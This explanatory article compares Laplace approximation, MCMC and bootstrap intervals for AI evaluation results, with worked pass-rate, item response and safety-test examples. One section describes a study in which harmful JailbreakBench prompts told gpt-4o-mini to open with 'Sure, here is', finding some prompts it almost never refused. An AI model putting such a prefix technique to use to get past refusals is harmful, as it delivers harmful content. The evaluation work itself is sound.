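# Laplace approximation and MCMC for estimating uncertainty in AI evaluation results

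## How the two methods turn evaluation data into an interval

The Laplace approximation and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) are two methods for estimating the uncertainty in a statistical estimate. Both are used in Bayesian statistics, which describes an unknown quantity with a probability distribution and updates that distribution as data arrive. Organisations that evaluate AI systems use them to put a range around published results, such as a model's pass rate on a set of tasks, its place on a scale of general capability, or how fast capability grows. The Laplace approximation replaces the exact distribution with a bell curve (a Gaussian, or normal, distribution) and is faster than MCMC, which draws thousands of samples from the exact distribution.

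A range matters because an evaluation covers only a sample of what a model can do. Suppose a model solves 14 of 20 tasks, a score of 70%. A model with a true success rate of 50% would score 70% or higher on about 6% of such tests, and one with a true rate of 85% would score 70% or lower on about 7%. If a developer has promised extra safeguards once the pass rate on dangerous tasks exceeds 50%, the developer cannot be sure from the score alone whether the model's true rate is above that threshold.

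Small tests are common. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, list 15 problems in the mathematics competition AIME, 75 machine-learning contests in MLE Bench, and about 300 problems in FrontierMath, spread over 23 categories. The textbook interval for such a test is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 test records with known pass rates and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. After a perfect score, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the model's true pass rate is certain to be 100%.

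### From a pass/fail record to a posterior

Let p stand for the model's unknown pass rate. The likelihood is the probability of the observed record under each possible value of p. If the tasks are independent and equally hard, 14 passes and 6 failures have a likelihood proportional to

p¹⁴(1 − p)⁶.

The prior is the distribution the analyst assigns to p before the test. A flat prior gives every rate between 0 and 1 the same weight. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior and rescales the product to make the total probability one. The result is the posterior, the probability distribution over the unknown quantities given the data. For pass/fail data and a flat prior, the posterior has a known formula, the beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures, which here is Beta(15, 7). Its middle 95% runs from 0.478 to 0.854, so a pass rate just under one half remains plausible.

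Statisticians call such a range a credible interval, meaning that p lies inside it with 95% probability, given the model and the prior. With confidence intervals, if someone repeated the whole test many times and computed an interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. People often read confidence intervals as if they were credible intervals. Researchers can use simulations to check how often each kind of interval contains the true rate, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the beta posterior did well on this measure even on small tests.

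### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

A single pass rate treats every task as equally hard. Item response theory (IRT), a family of models from educational testing, drops that assumption. In its common logistic form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Each test-taker, here an AI model, has an ability, θ, and each task, or "item", has a difficulty, b. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The item's discrimination, a, is the slope, which determines how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test-takers. When ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance of success is 73% if a = 1 and 95% if a = 3.

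The formula uses only the difference θ − b, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty does not change the predictions. Analysts therefore have to fix the scale themselves, for instance with a prior that gives abilities a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and any interval for ability is relative to that scale.

The likelihood is the product of one probability for each result in the table. With 50 AI models and 200 items, there are 10,000 results and 450 unknowns (50 abilities, 200 difficulties and 200 discriminations). The posterior has no closed-form formula, and finding an interval for one ability requires averaging over the other 449 unknowns. A grid with ten points per unknown would have 10⁴⁵⁰ points, too many to compute, so analysts use the Laplace approximation or draw samples with MCMC.

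### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred at the posterior's peak, and the curvature there sets the Gaussian's spread. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (Lovick, Yallup and Handley, 2026) gives the standard derivation. We write x for the full list of unknowns and ℓ(x) for the logarithm of the posterior.

1. Find the peak. An optimiser climbs ℓ until the slope is zero in every direction. This point, x̂, is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

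2. Expand ℓ around the peak to second order:

   ℓ(x) ≈ ℓ(x̂) + ½(x − x̂)ᵀH(x − x̂).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ at the peak, which measures how sharply ℓ curves. The first-order term vanishes because the slope at the peak is zero.

3. Invert the negative Hessian. The exponential of a quadratic is a Gaussian, and its covariance matrix is (−H)⁻¹. Inverting the whole matrix carries uncertainty about the items over into the uncertainty about each ability.

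4. Read off the interval. For the i-th unknown, the 95% range is x̂ᵢ plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the i-th diagonal entry of (−H)⁻¹.

For 14 passes in 20, ℓ(p) is 14 log p + 6 log(1 − p) plus a constant. Its slope is zero at p = 0.70, and its second derivative there is −14/0.7² − 6/0.3², or about −95.2. The approximation therefore has a variance of 1/95.2 and a standard deviation of 0.102, which gives an interval of 0.499 to 0.901. The exact interval was 0.478 to 0.854. Both ends of the approximate interval are too high, the upper one by almost five percentage points, because the approximation is a symmetric bell curve and the posterior has a longer tail towards low pass rates.

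The same steps give the uncertainty of an ability when the item parameters are already known. With a standard normal prior, the negative second derivative is 1 + Σa²P(1 − P), where the sum runs over the items and P is the predicted chance of success on each. Twenty items with a = 1 on which the model succeeds half the time add 5 to the prior's 1, and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.41. Twenty items on which it succeeds 98% of the time add only 0.39, and the standard deviation falls only to 0.85. A benchmark that a model has nearly mastered therefore gives little information about the model's ability, and the interval should be wide.

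The result depends on the scale on which the analyst fits the Gaussian. Stan, a widely used open-source program for Bayesian models, first maps every restricted parameter onto an unrestricted scale, as Stan's *Laplace Approximation* explains. It fits the Gaussian there, draws samples from it and maps them back. For a pass rate, the unrestricted scale is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). In the running example this gives an interval of 0.466 to 0.840, which is closer to the exact answer, and intervals computed this way always stay between 0 and 1. The peak also moves, from 0.70 to 0.68, because stretching an axis changes the density along it. Stan's *Laplace sampling* warns that the peak on the unrestricted scale generally matches neither the mean nor the peak on the original scale, so users need the draws even for a point estimate.

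The Bernstein–von Mises theorem justifies approximating the posterior with a Gaussian. It states that, as data accumulate, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred at the maximum-likelihood estimate (the parameter values under which the data are most probable), with a variance inversely proportional to the number of observations. In this limit, credible intervals are also confidence intervals. The classical version assumes that the observations are independent and come from the model, that the true parameter value is away from any boundary, and that the number of parameters stays fixed. It also assumes that the likelihood is smooth and informative about every parameter, that enough data can distinguish the true value from distant ones, and that the prior density is continuous and positive around the true value.

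IRT does not fit the condition of a fixed number of parameters well, because each new AI model adds an ability and each new item adds a difficulty and a discrimination. In *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions*, Katsevich (2023) studied the case where the number of parameters d grows with the sample size n. Accuracy in general requires d² to be far smaller than n, and she used a logistic-regression example to prove that this general requirement cannot be weakened. The table of 50 models and 200 items is far from meeting it, since 450² is 202,500 and there are only 10,000 results. The approximation may still be accurate for a single ability, because the requirement concerns the joint distribution of all 450 unknowns, and the distribution of one ability can be much closer to Gaussian than the joint distribution is. Particular statistical models can also behave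 differently. *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (2023) finds no universal rate at which the error grows with d, so an analyst must specify the statistical model before working out the rate. The same paper derives a correction for skew.

The theorem measures closeness by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance is 0.01, a nominal 95% Laplace interval holds at least 94% of the exact posterior. However, *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?* (Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick, 2022) points out that a small distance doesn't guarantee close means or variances. Moving 1% of a distribution's mass 1,000 units to the right changes it by only 0.01 in total variation but shifts the mean by 10. The paper derives error bounds for means and variances that an analyst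 can compute from the available data.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

MCMC is a family of algorithms that draw samples whose long-run distribution is the posterior. A 95% interval for one ability comes directly from its samples and runs from their 2.5th to their 97.5th percentile.

The simplest version of MCMC is Random Walk Metropolis. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Betancourt, 2017) uses it as a starting point. The algorithm proposes a small random move from the current value and divides the posterior density at the new value by the density at the old one. If the ratio is above one, the chain moves. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio, and if it stays, the algorithm records the old value again. In the running example, a chain at p = 0.70 would accept a proposed move to 0.80 with probability 0.57 and a move to 0.95 with probability 0.0015. As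 a result, the chain spends time at each value in proportion to its posterior probability. The rescaling constant in Bayes' rule, usually the hard part to compute, cancels out of the ratio.

The random walk works poorly with many unknowns, and Betancourt gives a geometric reason. If we divide space into equal boxes with one centred on the peak, that box has two neighbours in one dimension, 26 in three dimensions, and 3ᴰ − 1 in D dimensions. Almost all the volume lies away from the peak, and most of the probability lies in a thin shell some distance out. Random proposals mostly land beyond the shell, where the density is tiny, and the algorithm rejects them. Smaller steps raise the acceptance rate, but the chain then moves slowly.

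Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient of the log posterior to propose better moves. It treats the current point as a particle, gives it a random push and simulates its path. The particle's momentum keeps it from moving straight to the posterior's peak. The end of the path becomes the proposal, which is often far from the start but still likely to be accepted. The user has to choose how many steps to simulate, because too few bring back the random walk and too many make the path loop back on itself.

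*The No-U-Turn Sampler* (Hoffman and Gelman, 2011) introduced NUTS, an algorithm that automates that choice. NUTS extends the path forwards or backwards at random by one step, then two, then four, and stops when part of the path starts to double back. It then picks the next draw from the points along the path. Hoffman and Gelman say the computation needed for one independent draw grows roughly as D^(5/4) for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and D² for the random walk, where D is the number of unknowns. For 100 unknowns, those figures are 316 and 10,000, ignoring constant factors. NUTS is the default in Stan, according to Stan's *MCMC Sampling*.

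A finite MCMC run can still give misleading results. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) write in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that the behaviour of MCMC algorithms in finite time "can be almost arbitrarily bad". Analysts usually check for this by running several chains from scattered starting points and comparing them. Each chain begins with a warm-up, during which it finds the high-probability region and the software tunes the step size. The analyst discards the warm-up draws. In the online guide *Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, a Stan run with no length set produces four chains, each with 1,000 warm-up draws and 1,000 kept draws.

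R-hat measures whether the chains agree. For M chains of N draws each, let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the chain means. Then

R-hat = √( ((N − 1)W/N + V) / W ).

If all chains explore the same distribution, V is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. A larger value is a sign that at least one chain has missed part of the distribution. Current practice is to split each chain in half, which exposes slow drift, and replace the draws with their ranks before computing R-hat. To show why ranks help, Vehtari and colleagues built sets of four chains in which one chain had a third of the variance of the others. In 1,000 repetitions, the older R-hat stayed well under 1.1 despite this difference. They recommend running at least four chains and requiring an R-hat below 1.01.

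Chains can agree and still hold too little information, because successive draws resemble each other. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent draws that would be as informative:

ESS = N / (1 + 2Σρₖ),

where N is now the total number of draws and ρₖ is the correlation between draws k steps apart. If neighbouring draws correlate at 0.9 and the correlation decays geometrically, 4,000 draws are worth about 210. Vehtari and colleagues ask for at least 400, at which point the sampling error in a posterior mean is 5% of the posterior's standard deviation. That figure describes the middle of the distribution. The ends of an interval lie in the tails, where chains visit less often, so analysts should also check the tail ESS, which Stan computes at the 5% and 95% points.

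Divergences, which are specific to Hamiltonian methods, occur when the posterior curves too sharply for the step size and the simulated path breaks down. The sampler then skips that region, which biases the estimates, and collecting more draws does not remove the bias. Stan's *How to Diagnose and Resolve Convergence Problems* advises that even a few divergences after warm-up cannot safely be ignored when the results must be fully reliable.

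### What each method costs

After finding the peak, Stan's Laplace routine computes 2d gradients to build the Hessian for a model with d parameters. It then factorises the Hessian once, which takes time proportional to d³, and each draw takes time roughly proportional to d². For 100 parameters, building the Hessian takes 200 gradients. A default NUTS run makes 8,000 iterations across its four chains, so at 15 steps per iteration it needs 120,000 gradients. The difference matters when an evaluator refits a model every time a new AI system appears, or thousands of times in a simulation study.

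How long MCMC takes also depends on how the analyst writes the model. *Illustration of simple problematic posteriors* (Vehtari, 2021) gives an example from a regression on Finnish summer temperatures. Subtracting the middle year from the date variable, with no other substantive change, cut the average time per chain from 1.3 seconds to under 0.05. The two methods can also be combined, as Lovick and colleagues do by using a Laplace step for up to 25,600 nuisance parameters and a sampler for the few parameters of interest.

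### Four ways a posterior can depart from a bell curve

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the posterior using only the location of the posterior's peak and the curvature of the log posterior there. It is inaccurate when the rest of the posterior doesn't match that Gaussian.

- Skew. One tail is longer than the other, as with the pass rate above. The interval then sits too far to one side, even if its width is about right.

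- Heavy tails. Extreme values keep more probability than a Gaussian allows. Vehtari fitted a logistic curve to ten pass/fail results that the predictor separated perfectly, as when an AI agent passes every short task and fails every long one. Such data set no upper limit on the slope, so the prior has to. With a normal prior the 90% interval for the slope was 5.8 to 25; with a heavy-tailed Cauchy prior it was 7.5 to 80.

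- A boundary. A standard deviation cannot be negative, and a failure rate cannot fall below zero. In a model of temperatures grouped by year, Vehtari obtained a posterior mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.22 for the spread between years. A Gaussian with those values has a 95% interval that starts at −0.11. Working on a log scale removes the impossible values but often leaves skew, and in hierarchical models (where related quantities share a distribution whose spread the model also estimates) the posterior can narrow into a funnel.

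- Several peaks. The optimiser finds one of them, and the Laplace interval leaves out the rest.

MCMC does not assume a Gaussian shape, though some of these shapes slow it down as well. With the Cauchy prior, 4,000 draws had an effective size of only about 310. Separated peaks are worse. Vehtari built a posterior with two of them, and R-hat rose to 1.7 because different chains had settled on different peaks. That warning depends on luck. If each of four chains is equally likely to end at either peak, all four land on the same one in one run out of eight, and R-hat looks fine. (The 6% on Vehtari's page is the chance of missing one particular peak.)

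### The bootstrap

The bootstrap is a third way to get an interval, and it doesn't use a posterior. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the observed one, with replacement, so some results can appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the model to the new dataset. After many repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the estimates are the ends of the interval. For the 14 passes in 20, the resampled scores have a standard deviation of 0.102, the same as the Laplace approximation gives on the probability scale. The bootstrap requires no prior or Hessian, but the model must be completely refit for every resample.

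The bootstrap can only resample the observed results. If a model passes all 20 tasks, every resample is also a perfect score and the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples per dataset in their simulations, but on small tests the bootstrap intervals still contained the true value less often than they should.

Its main attraction for evaluators is that they can choose what to resample. Many benchmarks contain families of related tasks, and resampling whole families accounts for the chance that another benchmark would have included different ones. This works when there are many families. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template yields many variants. Nominal 95% intervals covered the true score 97% of the time when 100 problems came from 50 templates, but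 85% of the time when they came from 10. On SWE-bench Verified, which collects programming tasks from 12 code repositories, coverage was 53% when all 40 tasks came from two repositories. With a single repository, there was nothing to resample and coverage was zero.

### Three sources of error

An interval can be misleading because the computation is inaccurate, the statistical model has the wrong form, or the tasks do not represent what the evaluator cares about. The choice between Laplace and MCMC directly affects only the accuracy of the computation.

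Computational error is the difference between the reported interval and the interval from the model's exact posterior. For example, the upper end of the Laplace interval for 14 passes in 20 is five percentage points too high, and a short MCMC run leaves noise in its interval. More draws, a better scale or a different method can reduce this error.

Computing the posterior exactly does not correct a model that has the wrong form. The logistic curve assumes that success approaches certainty as tasks get easier. If an agent fails 5% of even trivial tasks because its tools crash, the fitted slope and ability will shift to accommodate those failures, and MCMC will reproduce the distortion. More data will not fix this. The posterior will typically still become narrow and Gaussian, but its width may not match how much the estimate would vary from one test to the next.

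An unrepresentative set of tasks can outweigh both. Qiu gave a small mathematics model 100 GSM-Symbolic problems at a time. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 when they came from 10. An ordinary interval that treats all problems as independent stayed about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. To correct this, Qiu used other questions to estimate how alike the variants of one template are, then widened the intervals by a factor of 1.32 for tests built from 50 templates, 1.99 for 20 and 2.77 for 10. Coverage on these tests returned to between 93% and 98%. On SWE-bench Verified, giving every eligible repository the same chance of selection also pulled the average score 3 to 4 points below the score on the full benchmark. A more exact posterior for the same 40 tasks would not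 remove this bias.

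## A safety test with one failure in fifty trials

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 50 harmful requests, and the model refuses 49 and complies with one. If the trials are independent and share one failure rate q, and the prior on q is flat, the posterior is Beta(2, 50), with a density proportional to q(1 − q)⁴⁹. The middle 95% of the posterior runs from 0.5% to 10.4%. If the developer has promised to release the model only when the upper end of this interval is below 10%, the model narrowly misses the threshold.

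### The same approximation on two scales

On the probability scale with a flat prior, the log posterior is log q + 49 log(1 − q) plus a constant. It peaks at q = 0.02, where its second derivative is −1/0.02² − 49/0.98², or about −2,551. The Laplace approximation therefore has a standard deviation of 0.0198 and a 95% interval of −1.9% to 5.9%. This is exactly the textbook interval, because the textbook standard error, √(0.02 × 0.98/50), is also 0.0198. Findings about how well the textbook interval works on pass/fail data thus also apply to this Laplace approximation.

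Moving to the log-odds scale multiplies the density by q(1 − q), which raises both exponents by one and moves the peak from 1/50 to 2/52, or 3.8%. In *Laplace Matching for fast Approximate Inference in Latent Gaussian Models*, Hobbhahn and Hennig (2021) build a general method on such changes of scale and credit the idea to a 1998 paper by David MacKay. For a Beta(α, β) distribution, the Gaussian on the log-odds scale has mean log(α/β) and variance (α + β)/(αβ). Here the mean is −3.22 and the variance is 0.52, so the interval runs from −4.63 to −1.81 in log-odds, or from 1.0% to 14.1% as a failure rate.

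| Method | 95% interval for the failure rate | Probability that the rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.5% to 10.4% | 3.1% |
| Laplace, probability scale | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.003% |
| Laplace, log-odds scale | 1.0% to 14.1% | 7.8% |

The Laplace approximation's upper bound is too low on the probability scale and too high on the log-odds scale, although the data and prior are the same. On the probability scale, the posterior has a long tail towards high failure rates, and a symmetric bell curve around 2% cuts it off. On the log-odds scale, the long tail runs towards a failure rate of zero, because rates of 0.1% and 0.01% are far apart in log-odds but hard to distinguish with 50 trials. The bell curve is symmetric, so it puts too much probability on the high side.

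With a limit of 10%, an evaluator using the probability scale would find the model well within the limit and release it, which is the wrong decision under the developer's rule. The log-odds scale happens to lead to the right decision. But if the rule instead required a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 10%, the model should pass, because the exact posterior gives 96.9%. The log-odds approximation gives only 92.2%, so an evaluator using it would block the model.

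Using the arcsine of the square root of the failure rate, an old transformation for proportions, gives an interval of 0.1% to 9.3%. *Likelihood approximations via Gaussian approximate inference* (2024) describes an alternative that keeps the log-odds scale but matches the Gaussian to the posterior's exact mean and variance instead of its peak and curvature. For this test, that gives 0.6% to 13.2%. Most of the error at the upper end remains because no Gaussian can reproduce the posterior's skew.

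### No failures at all

If the model refuses all 50 requests, the posterior is Beta(1, 51), whose density is proportional to (1 − q)⁵⁰ and highest at q = 0. The Laplace derivation requires a peak where the slope is zero, but the slope of the log posterior at q = 0 is −50. An analyst who used the curvature anyway would get a variance of 1/50 and an interval of −28% to 28%. The textbook standard error is zero, as it is after any perfect score. With a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, another common choice, the posterior density is infinite at zero, so there is no peak to expand around.

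The exact posterior does not have this problem. Its middle 95% runs from 0.05% to 7.0%. A one-sided range, from zero to 5.7%, makes more sense here because nothing in the data rules out a rate of zero.

The log-odds scale also gives a usable interval, because the density there always has a proper peak. The interval is 0.3% to 12.4%, though, so an evaluator who requires an upper end below 10% would withhold a model that never failed. With no failures, it takes 35 trials to bring the upper end below 10% under the exact posterior and 64 under the log-odds approximation. The error is on the cautious side, but if each trial is a day of expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), it adds 29 days of work.

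### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true pass rates from a flat distribution and, for each rate, simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). For every dataset they built intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%. The textbook and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely and were wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved. The Wilson score and beta posterior intervals had close to nominal coverage at all four sizes.

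This design favours the beta posterior because a credible interval has the right average coverage by construction when the true rates come from the same flat distribution used as the prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with true rates clustered around high, medium or low values, while keeping the flat prior in the analysis. The Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, but this excess width shrank fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. Fixing the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95% gave similar results.

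The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, also relies on a bell curve, but it computes the standard error implied by each candidate rate and keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed rate. A candidate of 10% implies a much larger standard error than the observed 2%, so high rates are harder to exclude. For one failure in 50, the interval is 0.4% to 10.5%, almost the same as the exact posterior gives. The method also works when the count is zero. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests language models for advice that drifts from the user's goal, reports a Wilson upper bound of 5.6% for 0 in 65 responses. The exact posterior under a flat prior would give 5.4%, and the log-odds Laplace approximation 9.8%.

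*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also reports simulations in which the textbook 95% interval covered the true rate too rarely. With fewer than 50 cases, coverage was often only about 92.5%, even when the true rate was between 50% and 70%. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals did not have this problem. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least its nominal coverage and is somewhat wider as a result.

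The textbook interval's coverage falls short by far more than two or three percentage points when failures are rare, as they usually are in safety tests. If the true failure rate is 2%, a test of 50 trials has no failures 36% of the time, and the resulting interval has zero width and misses the true rate. Overall, the textbook interval covers the true rate 64% of the time, compared with 92% for both the beta posterior and the log-odds approximation.

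For a release decision, the more important figure is how often an unsafe model passes. A model with a true failure rate of 10% fails two or fewer of 50 trials 11% of the time, and in all those cases the textbook upper bound is below 10%, so the model passes. With the exact posterior, it passes only if it has no failures, which happens 0.5% of the time. With the log-odds approximation, no model could pass a 50-trial test, however safe it was.

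Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook interval is adequate when its assumptions hold, but they argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests. Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) is the closest thing to a published reply. He ran his own simulations for tests of 15 to 100 items, and he also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate and warns strongly against the bootstrap.

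His disagreement is about comparisons of two models on the same questions. There he found that an adjusted version of the textbook interval, by Bonett and Price, had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method, produced fewer false positives in the worst case and ran much faster. He also reports that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 questions, though more data should improve it. The cause is probably the computation, which draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior and weights each by how well it explains the results. Fewer candidates fit as the data accumulate, and by a rough calculation the effective sample size is only around a hundred at 125 questions. If so, the statistical model is sound, and more draws or MCMC would fix the interval.

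### Refusal rates, one prompt at a time

The 50 trials above could be 50 different requests or one request sent 50 times. Language models usually sample their words from a probability distribution, so a model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt its own refusal rate and beta posterior.

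They tested OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of requests that models should refuse. Each prompt told the model to open its reply with a sentence beginning "Sure, here is". They labelled replies that opened with a standard refusal phrase as refusals and checked the rest by hand. They first ran the model without randomness, so that it always chose the most probable next word, and it refused 98 of the 100 prompts. They then switched the randomness on and analysed 10 and 50 replies per prompt, using a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which gives the most weight to refusal rates near 0 or 1.

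Together, the 100 posteriors give a distribution for the number of prompts the model refuses more than 95% of the time. After 50 replies per prompt the most probable number was 94, so about four prompts that had looked safe in the single-reply test fell short of that rate. The posterior for the lowest refusal rate also showed that there was at least one prompt the model almost never refused. This matters because an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and an average over all the prompts would have hidden it.

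Ten replies per prompt were too few for a threshold as high as 95%. Even if the model refuses a prompt all ten times, the posterior probability that its refusal rate exceeds 95% is only 69%. Fifty refusals out of fifty raise it to 98%. A Laplace approximation would do badly on these records. On the probability scale, the posterior density is infinite at a refusal rate of 100%, and on the log-odds scale, the approximation gives 88% instead of 98%. For a model that refused all 100 prompts every time, the approximation would lower the expected number of prompts above the threshold from 98 to 88.

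Longjohn and colleagues' intervals account only for the randomness in the replies. In a second experiment, they compared two models on 80 prompts and obtained a 95% interval of 51% to 53% for how often a judge preferred the first. An interval that allowed for a different choice of 80 prompts would be several times wider. The researchers also treat the prompts as unrelated. Hierarchical models, such as the UK AI Security Institute's model of pass rates grouped by task, instead estimate each item's rate partly from the results on related items.

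### Why this case needs neither method, and when the choice stops mattering

Standard statistical software returns the percentiles of a beta posterior in one line of code, so the Laplace approximation would save no time. MCMC would give the right answer plus some noise, which can matter close to a limit. With 4,000 independent draws from Beta(2, 50), the estimated upper end has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. With an effective sample size of 400, the minimum that Vehtari and colleagues recommend, the standard error is about 0.65 points, and roughly one run in four would put the upper end below 10%.

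The three intervals become more similar as the number of trials increases. The table shows the upper end of each 95% interval, with the observed failure rate held at 2%.

| Trials | Failures | Laplace, probability scale | Exact | Laplace, log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 5.9% | 10.4% | 14.1% |
| 200 | 4 | 3.9% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.9% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 2.39% | 2.43% | 2.45% |

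In every row, the upper end of the probability-scale interval is too low by the equivalent of about two failures, or roughly 2 divided by the number of trials. Reducing this error to a tenth of a percentage point takes about 2,000 trials.

The approximation is accurate with far fewer trials when passes and failures are both common. With 25 failures in 50 trials, the exact interval is 36.6% to 63.4%, and the approximation gives 36.1% to 63.9% on the probability scale and 36.7% to 63.3% on the log-odds scale. Its accuracy depends mainly on the count of the rarer outcome, and a model that is nearly safe enough to release will have failed very few trials.

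## A 500-parameter test model fitted both ways

For a single pass rate, an analyst can check the Laplace approximation against an exact formula. Item response models have no such formula, so the best reference is a long MCMC run. Lovick and colleagues compared the Laplace approximation with MCMC on a model with 501 unknowns from Inference Gym, a public collection of test problems for sampling algorithms.

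The data are synthetic. There are 400 test-takers and 100 questions, and with a quarter of the answers missing, 30,012 pass/fail results remain. On average, each test-taker has answered 75 questions and each question has 300 answers. The model is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(μ + aᵢ − bⱼ))),

where μ is the mean ability, aᵢ is how far test-taker i lies above or below that mean, and bⱼ is the difficulty of question j. Every question has a discrimination of one. Each aᵢ and bⱼ has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation one. The prior for μ has the same standard deviation and a mean of 0.75.

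### Integrating out 500 parameters

Lovick and colleagues did not fit one Gaussian to all 501 unknowns. They sampled μ and used the Laplace approximation only for the other 500:

1. Fix a value of μ and find the abilities and difficulties, ẑ, at the peak of the posterior for that μ.
2. Compute the 500 × 500 Hessian H at that peak.
3. Integrate over the 500 parameters as if their posterior were a Gaussian with that curvature. The result is a likelihood for μ alone:

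   log L(μ) ≈ log p(data, ẑ | μ) + 250 log(2π) − ½ log det(−H).

4. Pass L(μ) to a sampler, which proposes new values of μ and returns to step 1.

The determinant in step 3 measures how tightly the data and priors constrain the 500 parameters. If many different abilities and difficulties fit almost as well as the best ones at a given value of μ, the determinant is small and that value gets more weight. *On marginals and profiled posteriors for cosmological parameter estimation* (2024) gives an equivalent formula, which works only if the posterior is close to Gaussian in the remaining parameters at each value of the parameter of interest, though the parameter of interest can itself have a posterior of any shape.

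Step 4 used nested sampling, which starts with 500 values of μ drawn from the prior. It repeatedly discards the values with the lowest likelihood and replaces them with new draws of higher likelihood. The discarded values, suitably weighted, form a sample from the posterior. Nested sampling also estimates the evidence, the probability of the data under the whole model, which statisticians use to compare models.

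### How close the two fits were

The Laplace-based method gave a mean ability of 0.078 ± 0.110 (95% interval −0.138 to 0.294), and MCMC in Stan gave 0.074 ± 0.112 (95% interval −0.146 to 0.294). The gap of 0.004 between the two estimates is 4% of a standard deviation and could easily be sampling noise. Lovick and colleagues also ran NUTS on all 501 unknowns, and the lowest effective sample size for any parameter was 314. With 314 independent draws, the estimated mean would have a sampling error of 0.006, which is larger than the gap.

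Mean ability is an easy test for a Gaussian approximation, though. The data determine only the sums μ + aᵢ − bⱼ. The average of these sums over everyone and every question is μ plus the average a minus the average b, which the data determine to within about 0.014. Only the priors separate μ from the two averages. Under the priors, the average of 400 a's has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the average of 100 b's has one of 0.10. Together these give √(0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.112, the same standard deviation as in the Stan fit. Because the priors are exactly Gaussian, the approximation is almost certain to be accurate here.

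The individual abilities and difficulties are a better test. Lovick and colleagues fixed μ at 0.074, ran NUTS on the other 500 parameters and compared each one's posterior with its Laplace approximation. The posteriors were close to Gaussian, with an average excess kurtosis (a measure of tail weight that is zero for a Gaussian) of 0.026. The root-mean-square difference between the Laplace estimates and the NUTS means was 0.017 for abilities and 0.016 for difficulties.

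The difficulty estimates were less accurate relative to their uncertainty. Their Laplace standard deviations were about 5–10% too small, and their peaks were off by about 0.2 posterior standard deviations. The 0.2 figure may describe the worse cases. By a rough calculation, a difficulty with 300 answers has a posterior standard deviation of 0.14, so an error of 0.016 is only a little over 0.1 standard deviations.

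The method was also slow, taking 58 minutes on an NVIDIA H200 GPU against 102 seconds for NUTS on the same hardware, because every value of μ needs its own optimisation and Hessian. Lovick and colleagues point out that the two tasks differ, since their method also computes the evidence. An analyst who only wanted an interval for μ could evaluate L(μ) on a grid of 50 values, whereas nested sampling needs 500 evaluations to start. A single Laplace fit to all 501 unknowns would take even less computation, since it needs only one optimisation and one Hessian.

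### What the error does to a 95% interval

The table shows how much of the exact posterior a nominal 95% Laplace interval contains, assuming that the exact posterior is also Gaussian.

| Laplace standard deviation | Peak in the right place | Peak off by 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| 5% too narrow | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| 10% too narrow | 92.2% | 91.6% |

In the worst case, the interval loses 3.4 percentage points, far less than Qiu's intervals lost when the problems came from only a few templates.

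One-sided claims are affected more, because a shifted peak puts most of the error at one end of the interval. With a standard deviation 10% too narrow and a peak off by 0.2 standard deviations, the exact posterior has 5.9% of its probability beyond one end and 2.5% beyond the other, when both should be 2.5%. If an evaluator uses the first end as a safety limit, the chance that the true value lies beyond it is more than twice what was intended.

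### Small errors that add up

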